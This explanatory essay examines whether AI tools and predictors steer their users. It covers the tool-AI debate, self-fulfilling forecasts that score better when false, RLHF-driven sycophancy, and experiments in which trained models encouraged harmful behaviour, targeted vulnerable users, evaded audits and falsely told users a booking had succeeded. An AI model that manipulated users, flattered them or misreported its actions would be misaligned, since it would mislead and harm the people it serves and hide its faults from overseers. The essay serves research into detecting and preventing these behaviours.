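*Heart attack or stroke within 10 years: 20.0% untreated, 14.0% treated. Absolute risk reduction: 6.0 percentage points. Number needed to treat: 17. Myalgia: 5.0%.*

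Every patient with the same medical data gets the same lines, and the lines would not change if patients started to react to them differently. This program therefore does not steer anybody, by the same test that separated the plain route planner from the sponsored one.

However, the patient may not understand this answer. She may not know that myalgia is muscle pain, or that "number needed to treat" means that 17 people have to take the tablet for one of them to avoid a heart attack or stroke. If her beliefs scored 55 for accuracy after she read it, instead of the 90 they would score after she read A, the rule would have made them 35 points less accurate. The program can't correct this, because nothing in it refers to her.

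For a common question like this one, developers could write a better template, such as Answer A with blanks for the numbers. They would consider readers while writing it, but the program would only fill in the blanks. But if a hospital tried six templates and kept the one after which the most patients took the tablet, it would have selected the template for its effect, and the answers would steer patients again.

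One commenter on *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* explained why this gets harder as a system becomes more general. Explaining a route is simple because programmers have already worked out that a driver needs a line on a map. A system that solves problems in any field also has to communicate solutions in any field, including kinds its programmers never considered. It must work out for itself what would be useful for each question, whether a map or something else. The programmers have to define "useful", and if they define it badly, the system may trick the user into accepting a plan she would reject if she understood it.

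Another commenter thought that existing notations would be enough, such as a map for a route, a blueprint for a transistor, or a standard diagram for a piece of software. This is reasonable where experts already share a notation. Chess programs, for example, commonly display a score and the best line of play they have found, without predicting what a particular user will make of them. A strong player can learn a lot from this, though a beginner sees only a string of moves. But a superhuman plan may depend on ideas for which no notation exists.

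Karnofsky proposed something like the fourth rule in reply to Yudkowsky. He used AIXI, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter for an agent with unlimited computing power, because it was unusually precise. Karnofsky's version would compute the best policy but have no procedure for carrying it out. It would print the policy in readable form and answer questions about its effects, using a fixed algorithm "not driven by a utility function" for both. People would examine the results, adjust the program if the policy looked dangerous, and carry out a policy by other means only once they were satisfied with it.

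Yudkowsky replied that nobody could write that printing algorithm for AIXI. AIXI considers every program that could produce the data it receives, and these programs may represent the world in any way, so a fixed translator would have no single format to translate from. He accepted that developers might conceivably build another kind of superhuman planner whose reasoning people could read directly, or translate without calculating what people understand, but he thought this would be hard at the least. He also suspected that human speech works by anticipating its effects, even though talking doesn't feel like pursuing a goal.

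Karnofsky wasn't proposing AIXI as a practical design, and answered that programmers had often solved this sort of problem. For example, he couldn't have understood the raw calculations inside Google Maps, but the map display let him follow its predictions. Yudkowsky's counterexample was the program that won the Netflix Prize, a competition to predict which films people would like. It blended 107 algorithms, and he thought working out why it recommended a film would be far harder. Karnofsky guessed that its developers had good interfaces for this, but neither man had checked.

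Another suggestion was to have the program plan for an imaginary user who always does what it recommends. It would gain nothing from tricking this user, since a plain instruction would work just as well. If the objective was the user's happiness, the program would openly recommend taking drugs instead of manipulating her into it. Yudkowsky considered the idea ingenious in a way, but he asked how the program would report its plan to the real user, and whether it would also report its reasons. Under this suggestion, the real user's reaction would no longer affect which plan the program chooses, but it could still affect how the program explains that plan.

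### Does understanding people help or hurt?

Even a program that never scores its wording has to decide which effects of a plan to mention. Yudkowsky asked Karnofsky to imagine two plans for rescuing his grandmother from a burning house, one of which destroys her music collection. A person would certainly mention that loss, but a program will mention it only if some part of the program represents the fact that people value music. The program can't avoid the problem by listing every effect, because any action has so many that the user would never finish reading the list.

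To be useful, the program needs to know what its user cares about, and it can use the same knowledge to work out what would change her mind. If it can tell that losing the music would matter to her, it can also tell that she is more likely to accept the plan if nobody mentions the music. The argument from conceptual understanding is that a system that grasps human concepts well enough to interpret an open question and give a relevant answer also has much of the knowledge it would need to choose wording that influences people. This applies to Karnofsky's program, which has to work out what a user wants as well as a person would.

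The argument concerns what a system is able to do and doesn't show that the system will do it. Defenders of tools can use the same premise. One commenter pointed out that a program has to interpret language sensibly to usefully answer a question about how to cure cancer. Otherwise it might confuse the question with one about how long epoxy glue takes to cure. The commenter thought the same skill would lead it to reject "kill everyone" as a reading of the request. By this reasoning, a system that understands human language very well would also understand the instruction "inform me, do not manipulate me", and would recognise that answers B and C violate it.

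This is a good reply to stories in which a brilliant machine causes a disaster through a misreading that a child would avoid, but understanding a norm is different from being governed by it. A swindler, for example, has to know what an honest seller would say in order to sound like one. Yudkowsky stated the general principle as the orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence can serve any compact goal. Part of the thesis is that moral internalism is false, meaning that a mind could fully understand that something is right without being moved to do it. Yudkowsky challenged the economist Caplan to say which of his premises he denied. Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", but he was unsure about the other statements because he found them too full of jargon.

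The patient's case shows how a system could understand the norm against misleading people without using that knowledge. Suppose the program also predicts how likely she would be to call each answer misleading once she had seen all the figures: 5% for A, 60% for B and 85% for C. It then has a good working grasp of the norm, but if its objective is satisfaction, it still prints C because the score does not include these predictions. If developers add a rule that discards every answer above 20%, the program prints A, even though it understands no more than before.

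The reply and the rejoinder are therefore compatible. Understanding does not make a system honest by itself, but developers could not write the 20% rule for a program with no concept of what people find misleading. They also need a reliable connection between that concept and the choice of output, and a small slip in wording can break it. A commenter who signed as Eli sketched a planning system in which a model of the user would rank plans by how much she would like them. Eli had almost written "how likely the human is to approve them", then realised that this would reward the system for deceiving her. The system would also use the model to point out the consequences most likely to upset her, but Eli acknowledged that this would protect her very little if the system were optimising against her.

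### Which designs does the argument reach?

Some readers thought Yudkowsky had answered the wrong proposal. One wrote that *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* still seemed to be about agents, and described a tool as a decision-support system that applies a known method to a limited problem. Another used the distinction between scoring actions and scoring outputs, and asked whether a system is "optimizing the output or merely outputting optimization". A third argued that AIXI would be an agent even if it were connected only to a monitor, but that a version which displayed its best action would be a tool as long as it did not choose how to display it in an open-ended, goal-directed way.

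These readers were right about what Karnofsky had proposed. In *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he explicitly counted the map display as part of the software that has no utility to maximise. His later proposal explicitly ruled out a goal-driven printing algorithm. He did not have in mind a program that selects its explanations by predicting how users will respond, so the patient example does not describe a fault in the tool he proposed.

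They were also right about narrow systems in general. A route planner whose display people designed has no use for a model of the driver's beliefs, and a faster search would not give it one. The same is true of a system that prints circuit designs in a standard notation for engineers.

Yudkowsky's argument is strongest against the system that Karnofsky's supporters also hoped for, one that answers any question and explains itself to anybody. If developers make it intelligible by scoring explanations on what readers come to believe, do or feel, it selects its outputs for their effects and is an agent in its reporting step, even if its planning is harmless. His argument does not establish that developers have to build the reporting step this way. He showed that one natural method was dangerous and that one alternative failed for AIXI, a peculiar case because its internal representations could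 be anything. Karnofsky admitted limited success in making his idea of a tool precise.

Language models have since provided another way to produce explanations. A model trained only to predict human text can explain many things clearly because it imitates human explainers, who thought about their readers. Its explanations can still mislead, because the text it imitates also includes advertisements and propaganda, but producing readable explanations without a goal-driven reporting step now looks easier than Yudkowsky expected. However, the method has been tried mostly on subjects that some people already understood, and there are no human explanations to imitate for a plan that no human has understood.

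## Can a system rewarded only for accuracy change what it predicts?

The cholesterol program misled its patient when its developers scored her behaviour or her satisfaction. Developers could instead score a system on how closely its forecasts match what later happens. This seems much safer because the objective doesn't mention readers, but people who act on a forecast can change the event it describes. The system can then improve its score by changing the event as well as by estimating it better.

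A prediction is performative if publishing it changes the chance of the predicted event. Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term to machine learning in *Performative Prediction* (2020). According to *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), such predictions occur whenever a model makes predictions about people, and sometimes influence is the purpose, as when a doctor forecasts an illness in order to prevent it. The influence can also go against the forecaster's wishes. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes both self-defeating and self-fulfilling predictions.

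### How a score can reward predictability

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. One common rule, the Brier loss, squares the difference between the announced probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower loss is better. A forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance loses 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry.

If p is the announced probability and q is the true one, the expected loss is

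q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

On the right-hand side, (p − q)² measures how far the forecast is from the true probability, and q(1 − q) measures how unpredictable the event is, from 0 for a certainty to 0.25 for a coin toss. Forecasts don't affect whether it rains, so the forecaster can't change q and does best by announcing it. This makes the Brier loss a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets its best expected score (here, the lowest expected loss) by stating its true probability, provided the forecast does not affect the event.

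When people react to the forecast, q depends on p. The forecaster can then also reduce its loss by announcing a number that makes the event easier to predict.

### Two accurate forecasts for one bank

Suppose a newspaper publishes an AI system's forecast of whether a bank will fail. If the forecast is below 50%, savers leave their money in the bank, and it has a 20% chance of failing. If the forecast is 50% or higher, savers rush to withdraw their money, and the bank has a 98% chance of failing.

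A fixed point is a prediction that is correct once people have reacted to it. This bank has two, 20% and 98%. A forecast of 40% is not a fixed point, because the bank would then fail only 20% of the time.

Both fixed points are accurate, so (p − q)² is zero for each, but their expected losses differ:

- Announcing 20% gives 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.
- Announcing 98% gives 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196.

A system that minimises its expected loss, taking the savers' reaction into account, announces a 98% chance of failure, and the bank almost certainly fails. The system brings the bank down only because it can forecast a near-certain failure more accurately than a probable survival. It has steered the savers, but it hasn't obviously manipulated them, because the forecast is true and gives them a good reason to withdraw their money.

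The system would select a good outcome just as readily. If savers' calm reduced the bank's chance of failure to 1%, announcing 1% would give a loss of 0.0099, so the system would announce that instead. Among fixed points, it selects the one farthest from 50%. Hudson (2024) warns in *Joint Scoring Rules* that pressure of this kind could push inflation, crime or health in harmful directions. Hudson's most extreme example is that dead people are much more predictable than living ones. The objective does create an incentive to cause deaths, but it would matter only for a system whose forecasts could bring about so large a change.

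The system's record would not reveal the problem. If it made the same choice for 100 such banks, about 98 would fail, and it would look like an excellent forecaster. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows more generally that a predictor can shape the data while its predictions remain computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes, which roughly means that no efficient test can tell them apart. To detect the problem, an auditor would need to know what would have happened after the other forecast, and the record contains no such cases.

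### When the best-scoring forecast is false

The bank forecast was at least accurate. Another system might forecast whether a town's petrol stations will run dry at the weekend. Drivers who expect a shortage fill their tanks early, so if the system announces a probability p, the chance of a shortage is 0.3 + 0.5p. The only fixed point, where the announced probability equals the actual chance, is 60%, since 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6.

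| Announced chance | True chance | Inaccuracy (p − q)² | Unpredictability q(1 − q) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 0.0900 | 0.2100 | 0.30 |
| 30% | 45% | 0.0225 | 0.2475 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.2400 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 70% | 0.0100 | 0.2100 | 0.22 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.0400 | 0.1600 | 0.20 |

The expected loss simplifies to 0.3 − 0.1p, so it falls as the forecast rises. The system scores best by forecasting a certain shortage, although it calculates that this forecast will lead to a shortage only 80% of the time. The exaggeration adds 0.04 to the expected loss, but making the event more predictable subtracts 0.08. The town gets a false forecast and more shortages than an honest forecast would have caused. This is manipulation, because the drivers act on a number that is wrong by the system's own calculation.

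The fixed point doesn't give the lowest loss here, and the reason is general. If the true chance moves by s for each unit change in the forecast p, raising p slightly from a fixed point changes the Brier loss at a rate of s(1 − 2p). This rate is zero only if small changes in the forecast don't affect the event or if the fixed point is exactly 50%. Otherwise, the system can reduce its loss by moving its forecast slightly away from the truth in one direction.

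Switching to another common scoring rule doesn't remove the incentive. The logarithmic score, which developers use to train language models to predict the next word, has no limit on its penalty for being certain and wrong, so the system would announce about 82% instead of 100%. A shortage would then happen about 71% of the time.

### Can a better scoring rule restore honesty?

In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) proved that every strictly proper scoring rule (one for which the truth is the only best answer when forecasts have no influence) can favour a false forecast when people react to forecasts. For any such rule and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, some possible reaction makes that probability the only correct forecast but lets a false one score better. This is true even if the reaction is weak,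 so that the true probability always moves less than the forecast does.

Such cases are also typical. Oesterheld and colleagues considered reactions drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions. Leaving aside forecasts at the extremes, the chance that the best-scoring forecast is a fixed point is zero. As in the petrol example, a fixed point can be optimal only if the slope of the expected score happens to be zero exactly there.

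Their own illustration is a bank run with a smoother reaction than the one above. When the newspaper announces p, the probability of a run is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

This has fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. The system minimizes its expected Brier loss by announcing that a run is certain, and the run then happens 94.6% of the time. Its expected loss is 0.054, compared with 0.09 for the best of the three honest forecasts.

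How false the forecast can be depends on how much influence it has. For a yes-or-no event scored by the Brier loss, the error is at most half of s, the rate at which the true chance follows the forecast. The limit is 25 percentage points when s = 0.5, as in the petrol example, and 10 points when s = 0.2. If the chance of an event is 0.7 + 0.2p, where p is the forecast, the honest forecast is 87.5%, but the best-scoring one is 100%, and the event then happens 90% of the time. In simulations by Oesterheld and colleagues, errors reached this limit for values of s up to 0.5. Above that they shrank, partly because the true chance follows the forecast so closely that the forecast can't be as far off.

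They also simulated events with five possible outcomes, using 948 randomly generated reactions. The best-scoring forecast was off by 0.10 on average, measured as the square root of the summed squared errors over the five probabilities. The reactions were artificial, and real readers may respond far less, but the simulations show that large errors do not require a carefully chosen case.

For yes-or-no events, developers who know a limit on the forecast's influence can design a scoring rule that makes the error as small as they like. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that any such rule must reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. They compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy when the probability is near two-thirds and a few cents when it is near one-half. A model trained this way might forecast badly wherever the reward for accuracy was small.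 With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small, and the remaining error grows at least in proportion to the influence when the influence is small.

Even under a rule that guarantees near-honesty, a system choosing between several honest forecasts would have a reason to announce the highest or the lowest fixed point. The bank's savers would get an accurate forecast, but what happened to their bank would depend on the scoring rule.

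### Forecasting each choice separately

One apparent solution is to forecast the outcome of each possible response. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give the example of a simplified epidemic. If the forecast chance of many infections is above one-half, the government imposes distancing and there are few infections. Otherwise, it does nothing and there are many. No single forecast can be correct, but a forecast of many infections without distancing and few with it is correct whatever the government does. This works when the forecast affects the event only through the government's decision.

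Scoring such forecasts creates a new problem, because only the choice people actually make produces an outcome. Hudson illustrates this with an example from Othman and Sandholm. Suppose a manager will pick whichever of two projects the forecaster rates as more likely to succeed. Project A has a 50% chance of success and project B has a 25% chance. If the forecaster is honest, the manager picks A, and the forecaster's expected Brier loss is 0.25. If it claims that A has only a 20% chance, the manager picks B, and its expected loss falls to 0.1875. The lie goes undetected because the manager never tries A.

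Hudson proposes using two forecasters and scoring each by how much better it does than the other. Neither then gains by steering the manager to an easier project, because that helps both equally. If the manager believes the more favourable forecast for each project, then in every equilibrium (where neither forecaster can gain by changing only its own report) the manager picks the best project and both forecasters are honest about it. Hudson also proved that only this kind of competitive scoring can achieve this without building the manager's preferences into the score. The proof assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities.

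Hudson tested the idea in a small simulated world with eight actions and eight outcomes. Models trained without competition became the most accurate about whichever action the user chose, because they influenced the choice. Their accuracy across all actions fell sharply, and the user stopped benefiting from further training. When models were trained with competition, both accuracy and the user's results kept improving. Hudson acknowledged that nobody had yet shown this in a realistic setting.

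Boeken and colleagues proved that ordinary scoring rules generally fail for conditional forecasts too, and proposed two solutions. One ties the forecaster's score to the decision-maker's utility, which somebody must specify. The other scores only an estimate of the gap between the forecast and the true distribution. For the Brier score, this means keeping (p − q)² and dropping q(1 − q). In the petrol example, the penalty would then be 0.04 for announcing 100% and zero for announcing 60%, so the system would give the accurate forecast.

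Nobody observes q directly, but if two similar towns read the same forecast and react independently, with outcomes y₁ and y₂, then (p − y₁)(p − y₂) equals (p − q)² on average. This method doesn't work for the many important events that happen only once. And the bank's two fixed points would both get a perfect score of zero, so the score would not distinguish between them.

In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) constructed simple rules that remove the incentive to manipulate in a model of yes-or-no forecasts with audits. The later theorems show how hard it is to extend this result to events with more outcomes.

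### Making later questions easier

In the examples so far, the system minimised its loss on one question. If it minimises its total loss over many questions, it can gain from a false forecast that has no effect on the event it describes.

Suppose a firm asks whether its largest customer will leave. The chance is 30% whatever the system says. But if the system gives a chance of 50% or more, the firm cancels its experimental products and sells only established ones. Either way, the firm then asks ten more questions, each about whether a product will meet its sales target. An experimental product meets its target 50% of the time, for an expected loss of 0.25 per question. An established product meets its target 90% of the time, for an expected loss of 0.09.

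- If the system honestly announces 30%, its expected total is 0.21 + 10 × 0.25 = 2.71.
- If it announces 50%, its expected total is 0.25 + 10 × 0.09 = 1.15.

The lie adds 0.04 to the system's total on the first question and subtracts 1.6 on the others. The more questions the total includes, the more accuracy the system can give up on any one of them and still lower the total. It could also lower the total by discouraging users from asking hard questions, for example by giving useless answers to them.

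A myopic system, which counts only its loss on the current question, would announce 30%. Myopia would not protect the bank's savers or the town's drivers, because in those cases influencing the outcome lowers the system's loss on the current question.

### Forecasts that lose touch with the facts

A system might also drift towards forecasts that are correct but have little to do with the situation before the forecast. Armstrong's *Predicting perverse donors* describes a donor who has written a cheque for £1,000,000 but first asks the recipient to predict the gift. The donor then gives one pound less than the prediction, so the only accurate prediction is zero, and the recipient gets nothing. If the donor instead gives one pound more than the prediction, up to a limit of £2,000,000, the only accurate prediction is £2,000,000.

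Neither result depends on the original cheque or the size of the donor's adjustment, since a penny would lead to the same extremes as a pound. If the generous donor gives nothing to anyone who predicts more than £1,999,999, no prediction is accurate.

Armstrong accepted that few real donors behave like this. People usually have reasons for their actions that a forecast won't change, and he thought that self-fulfilling predictions in areas such as politics mostly concern events that could already have gone either way. He was more worried about forecasts that suggest a new course of action. In his example, the owner of a profitable company asks an AI to predict next year's profit, and it answers zero. The owner concludes that the AI has foreseen a disaster and closes the company, which makes the forecast correct. If the AI had predicted an enormous profit, the owner might have put everything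 into the one risky project that could produce it.

He feared that a system might learn this gradually. Its ordinary forecasts would slightly change what people do, the more self-confirming ones would succeed, and the system would learn from those successes how to manipulate its readers. One commenter assumed a different kind of learning and objected that a simple sequence predictor could not do this, because its past training data would contain no such effects.

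### When does a predictor count its own influence?

*The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), a short story by the agent foundations researcher Abram Demski, follows people at a company as they argue about whether its general-purpose prediction machine is dangerous. An intern points out that several predictions might each come true if announced, so the machine will have to choose among them. An engineer doubts that it makes any such choice, since it just reports what it expects to observe. A mathematician observes that training always moves the machine's output towards what happened, whereas reinforcement learning searches for whatever earns the most reward. Such a machine need not settle on a self-fulfilling prophecy, and its predictions might go in circles or wander. An economist compares the training to a prediction market, where people profit from correct forecasts. In a real market, a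 trader who can influence an event may also profit by betting that it will happen and then making it happen.

The mathematician is right about a system that developers fit to past data. Suppose the training records cover many weekends, 60% of which had shortages. Those weekends are over, so the system's outputs during training can't change them. Announcing 60% gives an average loss of 0.24, and announcing 100% gives 0.40. When the forecast could still affect the drivers, announcing 100% gave 0.20 and was the best choice. The q(1 − q) term is constant during training on past data, so training reduces the loss only by bringing p closer to q. The same is true when losses are summed over millions of past questions, because the answer to one does not affect the difficulty of the next.

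Each of the incentives above therefore depends on the same condition: some process must select or optimise the system's forecasts with the system's own influence counted in the score. Hudson lists four ways this could happen without developers deliberately setting it up:

- The system searches through candidate forecasts and picks the one with the best expected score, either because developers built it that way or because it learned to.
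- Some selection process other than ordinary training, such as competition between products, favours systems whose published forecasts came true.
- A system trained only on past data learns to pursue a good score, and continues to do so in use, where it knows that its forecasts have effects.
- Developers come to build powerful models by a method other than gradual adjustment of parameters.

The search route is the clearest, since it puts the bank calculation into practice. The competition route requires no foresight from the system. The generalisation route is more speculative, because training on past data rewards accurate estimates whether or not the system aims to score well. But such training could not rule out that aim, since systems with and without it would behave identically on past questions. Retraining a system on the results of its own published forecasts is a separate case, because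 those results already include the system's influence.

Hudson's toy experiments suggest that this condition matters. The models learned to influence the user when the training calculation explicitly included the effect of their forecasts on the user's choice. When Hudson then removed that effect from the calculation, the behaviour declined, although one form of competitive training reduced it faster and further.

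A predictor might make self-fulfilling prophecies even without comparing scores. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness* describes a hypothetical system that has no detailed model of itself but has noticed that a certain predictor's forecasts always seem to come true. If it works out what that predictor will say and treats this as evidence about the event, it can end up making a self-fulfilling prophecy. This would be influence but not steering, because nothing selected the prophecy for its effect. Savers could lose their money either way, but the distinction matters to developers, who would have to correct how the system reasons about itself rather than what it is scored on.

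### Allowing for reactions without exploiting them

Fornasiere and colleagues point out that a system designed to avoid these problems by ignoring its own influence would make systematic errors. Suppose shortages occur on 30% of weekends when nobody publishes a forecast. A system that learned from those weekends would announce a 30% chance, but drivers would react to the forecast and shortages would occur on 45% of weekends. However, a system that takes its influence into account might have an incentive to use that influence.

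*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between predicting the effects of one's own outputs and choosing outputs to bring about a preferred outcome. In the petrol example, an honest system uses its knowledge of drivers to work out that their reactions make 60% the correct forecast, and announces it. The system that announces 100% has the same knowledge but uses it to find the number with the lowest loss.

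This makes it harder to recognise steering from the outside. The plain route planner would have printed the same sentence however drivers reacted, but even an honest forecaster has to change its forecast when people's reactions change the truth. A better test keeps the honest forecast correct and changes only what would happen after a different forecast. Suppose the bank still fails 20% of the time after a forecast below 50%, but a panic now brings it down 70% of the time instead of 98%. Announcing 70% would give a loss of 0.21, compared with 0.16 for announcing 20%, so the loss-minimising system switches from predicting failure to announcing 20%. The 20% forecast is exactly as accurate as before, so the system has switched only because the outcome of a panic became harder to predict.

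A system can find an honest forecast without comparing losses in this way. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a procedure that starts with a provisional forecast and predicts the event's chance given that forecast. It then chooses the best forecast for that chance, treating the chance as fixed, and repeats the process with the new forecast. In the petrol example, a starting forecast of 30% leads to 45%, then 52.5%, then 56.25%, and approaches 60%. For the bank, starting from 30% leads to 20%, and starting from 60% leads to 98%. The starting point determines which forecast the savers read, and the procedure does not favour a forecast because it makes the outcome easier to predict.

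Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that when several predictions are consistent, the system could pick the one that commits least to a particular future. That would save the original bank, since 20% is less definite than 98%. But the rule doesn't take consequences into account, so it can also lead to terrible ones. If the chance of failure were 1% with calm savers and 70% in a panic, the system would announce 70% and start the panic. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) likewise shows that methods for finding stable predictions can end up at the point with the highest loss.

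Oesterheld and colleagues suggest limiting the use of a system that reports fixed points to cases where there is exactly one fixed point and it is desirable. To follow this advice, the newspaper would need to know, before asking for a forecast, how savers would react to each possible one.

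## Can training give an answering system a stake in its users' behaviour?

The bank forecaster had a written objective, so a critic could work out which forecast it would prefer, but nobody writes down what a finished chat model prefers. Its developers train a network on human text, adjust it with rewards, compare several versions and release one. A tendency to steer readers could enter at any of these stages without anyone intending it. The model might pick it up by imitating people who wrote to persuade, or from rewards for approval. Developers might retrain or select models on data that earlier answers have shaped. Training might also produce an inner optimiser, a learned process inside the network that pursues an aim of its own.

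### Imitating people who wrote to persuade

In the first phase of training, a language model is scored on how well it predicts the next word, regardless of how readers react. But many of the people whose text it learns from wrote with their readers' reactions in mind. Fornasiere and colleagues point out that people write to persuade, entertain or coordinate, so a model that predicts their text also learns how they pursue goals through language.

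Suppose a charity opens its letters with the story of one child because such letters bring in more money. A model that learns to imitate these letters well will open the same way. The charity would change the letter if donors stopped responding, but the model would keep using the same opening until someone retrained it on newer letters, because it has not learned the charity's aim of raising money. Training favours such text only where persuasive writing is likely, so a question about which phone to buy is more likely to get a persuasive answer than one about boiling points.

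Bengio and colleagues suspect that a model that imitates people may pick up human drives, such as self-preservation, along with human phrasing. They offer this as a plausible argument, not an experimental result. Even for sycophancy, a model's tendency to say what the user wants to hear, Williams, Carroll and colleagues considered it unclear in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) how much comes from the original training text and how much from later training.

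### Rewarding approval

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which commonly follows the first phase, developers ask people to compare pairs of answers. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer people prefer, and training then makes the system more likely to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Because the score depends on a reader's reaction, this training clearly provides a signal for steering readers.

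Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model more sycophantic. In their idealised account, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(β × reward), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. The number β measures how hard training pushes towards high rewards.

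Suppose a user believes something false and the original model agrees with him 20% of the time. If the reward model scores agreement one point above correction, the trained model agrees 40% of the time when β is 1, 65% when β is 2 and 83% when β is 3. This doesn't require the model to plan. Training only makes an existing kind of answer more common, so if the original model never agreed with the false belief, the trained model wouldn't either.

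The effect of a mild preference among raters can depend on β. Suppose the model has ten equally likely ways of agreeing with the user and one way of correcting them. Raters prefer nine of the agreeing answers to the correction 55% of the time, but they prefer the correction to the tenth, a grovelling one, 99% of the time. On the usual scale, the nine answers each score 0.2 above the correction and the tenth scores 4.6 below it. The average agreeing answer therefore scores lower than the correction, and very light training makes the model agree less often. But at β = 1, training almost eliminates the grovelling answer and makes the other nine more common, so the model agrees more often than it did before training.

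Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models on prompts in which a user had suggested a wrong answer to a factual question or challenged a correct one. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of replies grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreeing replies had scored higher and fell on the others.

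Raters may prefer a reply that agrees with a user's mistake because agreeing feels kind, or because they share the mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that if the second reason matters much, sycophancy should be worse when the person who asks the question also rates the answer, as is always the case with the thumbs-up button.

They also derived a penalty that subtracts just enough from the reward to stop agreement with false beliefs from increasing. In the first example, the penalty would be the one point by which agreeing with a false belief outscores correcting it. This method depends on a program that can reliably recognise such agreement, and the system may learn during training to exploit that program's mistakes.

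### Simulated users with a weakness

Williams and colleagues tested how far training on user approval could change a model's behaviour. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that its developers had trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. Training then reinforced well-rated conversations and discouraged badly rated ones. The experimenters repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

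The conversations covered four situations, and the model learned a different fault in each:

- Users described a destructive desire, such as taking drugs, and the model learned to encourage it.
- Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and the model learned to leave out the bad consequences.
- Users asked political questions, and the model learned to agree strongly with even the most extreme views.
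- Users wanted to book a ticket but the booking failed, and the model learned to say that it had succeeded.

In these tests every simulated user rewarded bad answers, which is unrealistic. In another test of the first situation, only some users rewarded them, and their background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when these users made up only 2% of the total, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice. An auditor who read 100 random conversations would have about a 13% chance of finding none with a vulnerable user.

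Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after this training. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's test scores. The experimenters also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking conversations, a model trained on the filtered data learned to talk users out of the trip rather than falsely claim success. For example, it asked whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. This was subtler and probably harder to detect.

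The main limitation is that the experimenters built the weakness into the simulated users. Williams and colleagues acknowledged that one of the four situations was unrealistic and that they had not tested real users. Their training also counted only one or two replies, because training over longer conversations was unstable. They found the same kind of harm in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so it wasn't limited to Llama. The experiment shows that this sort of training can lead a model to find and exploit a small group of susceptible users if one exists, but it doesn't measure how large that group is.

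### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Within six months, a milder version of the problem reached the public. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the earlier version the next day, which took about 24 hours.

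The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone but had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In some cases, the model's memory of earlier conversations made the problem worse.

OpenAI's checks before release didn't catch the sycophancy. None of them tested for it, and the results of the other tests generally looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but in an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group of users and compares the results, people seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it on that basis. Approval had therefore favoured the sycophantic model twice, as a reward in training and as a reason to release it. OpenAI later said that it would add sycophancy tests and let concerns about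 behaviour block a release even when A/B results were good.

OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should penalise flattery that users come to regret, but it would still score answers by their effect on users, only over a longer period. Williams and colleagues expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for training on long-term results improve.

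### How often do newer models give way?

*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured how long chat models hold a correct position against a user who will not accept it. A language model played the user. It opened with a question that assumed something false or a request for advice based on a stereotype, then wrote a new objection to each reply for up to 25 turns. The tested model "collapsed" if it asserted the false claim or the stereotype in its own voice, without conditions. Each scenario had 100 questions.

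| Model | False facts: collapse within 5 turns | Within 25 turns | Stereotypes: collapse within 5 turns | Within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The figures for false facts include 2 to 8 questions per model that the model got wrong from the start. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged the replies, including its own. A human annotator agreed with its verdict on 88% of a sample of 100 replies.

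These rates do not describe ordinary conversations, since few people would argue for 25 turns about a fact such as how traffic lights detect cars. They also depend heavily on the simulated user. When Tang and colleagues used a fixed script of objections against DeepSeek V4 Pro, the model collapsed within five turns on 20% of the false facts instead of 50%. Emotional appeals weakened the model's position most often, in 44% of the turns that used them, compared with 20% for appeals to logic.

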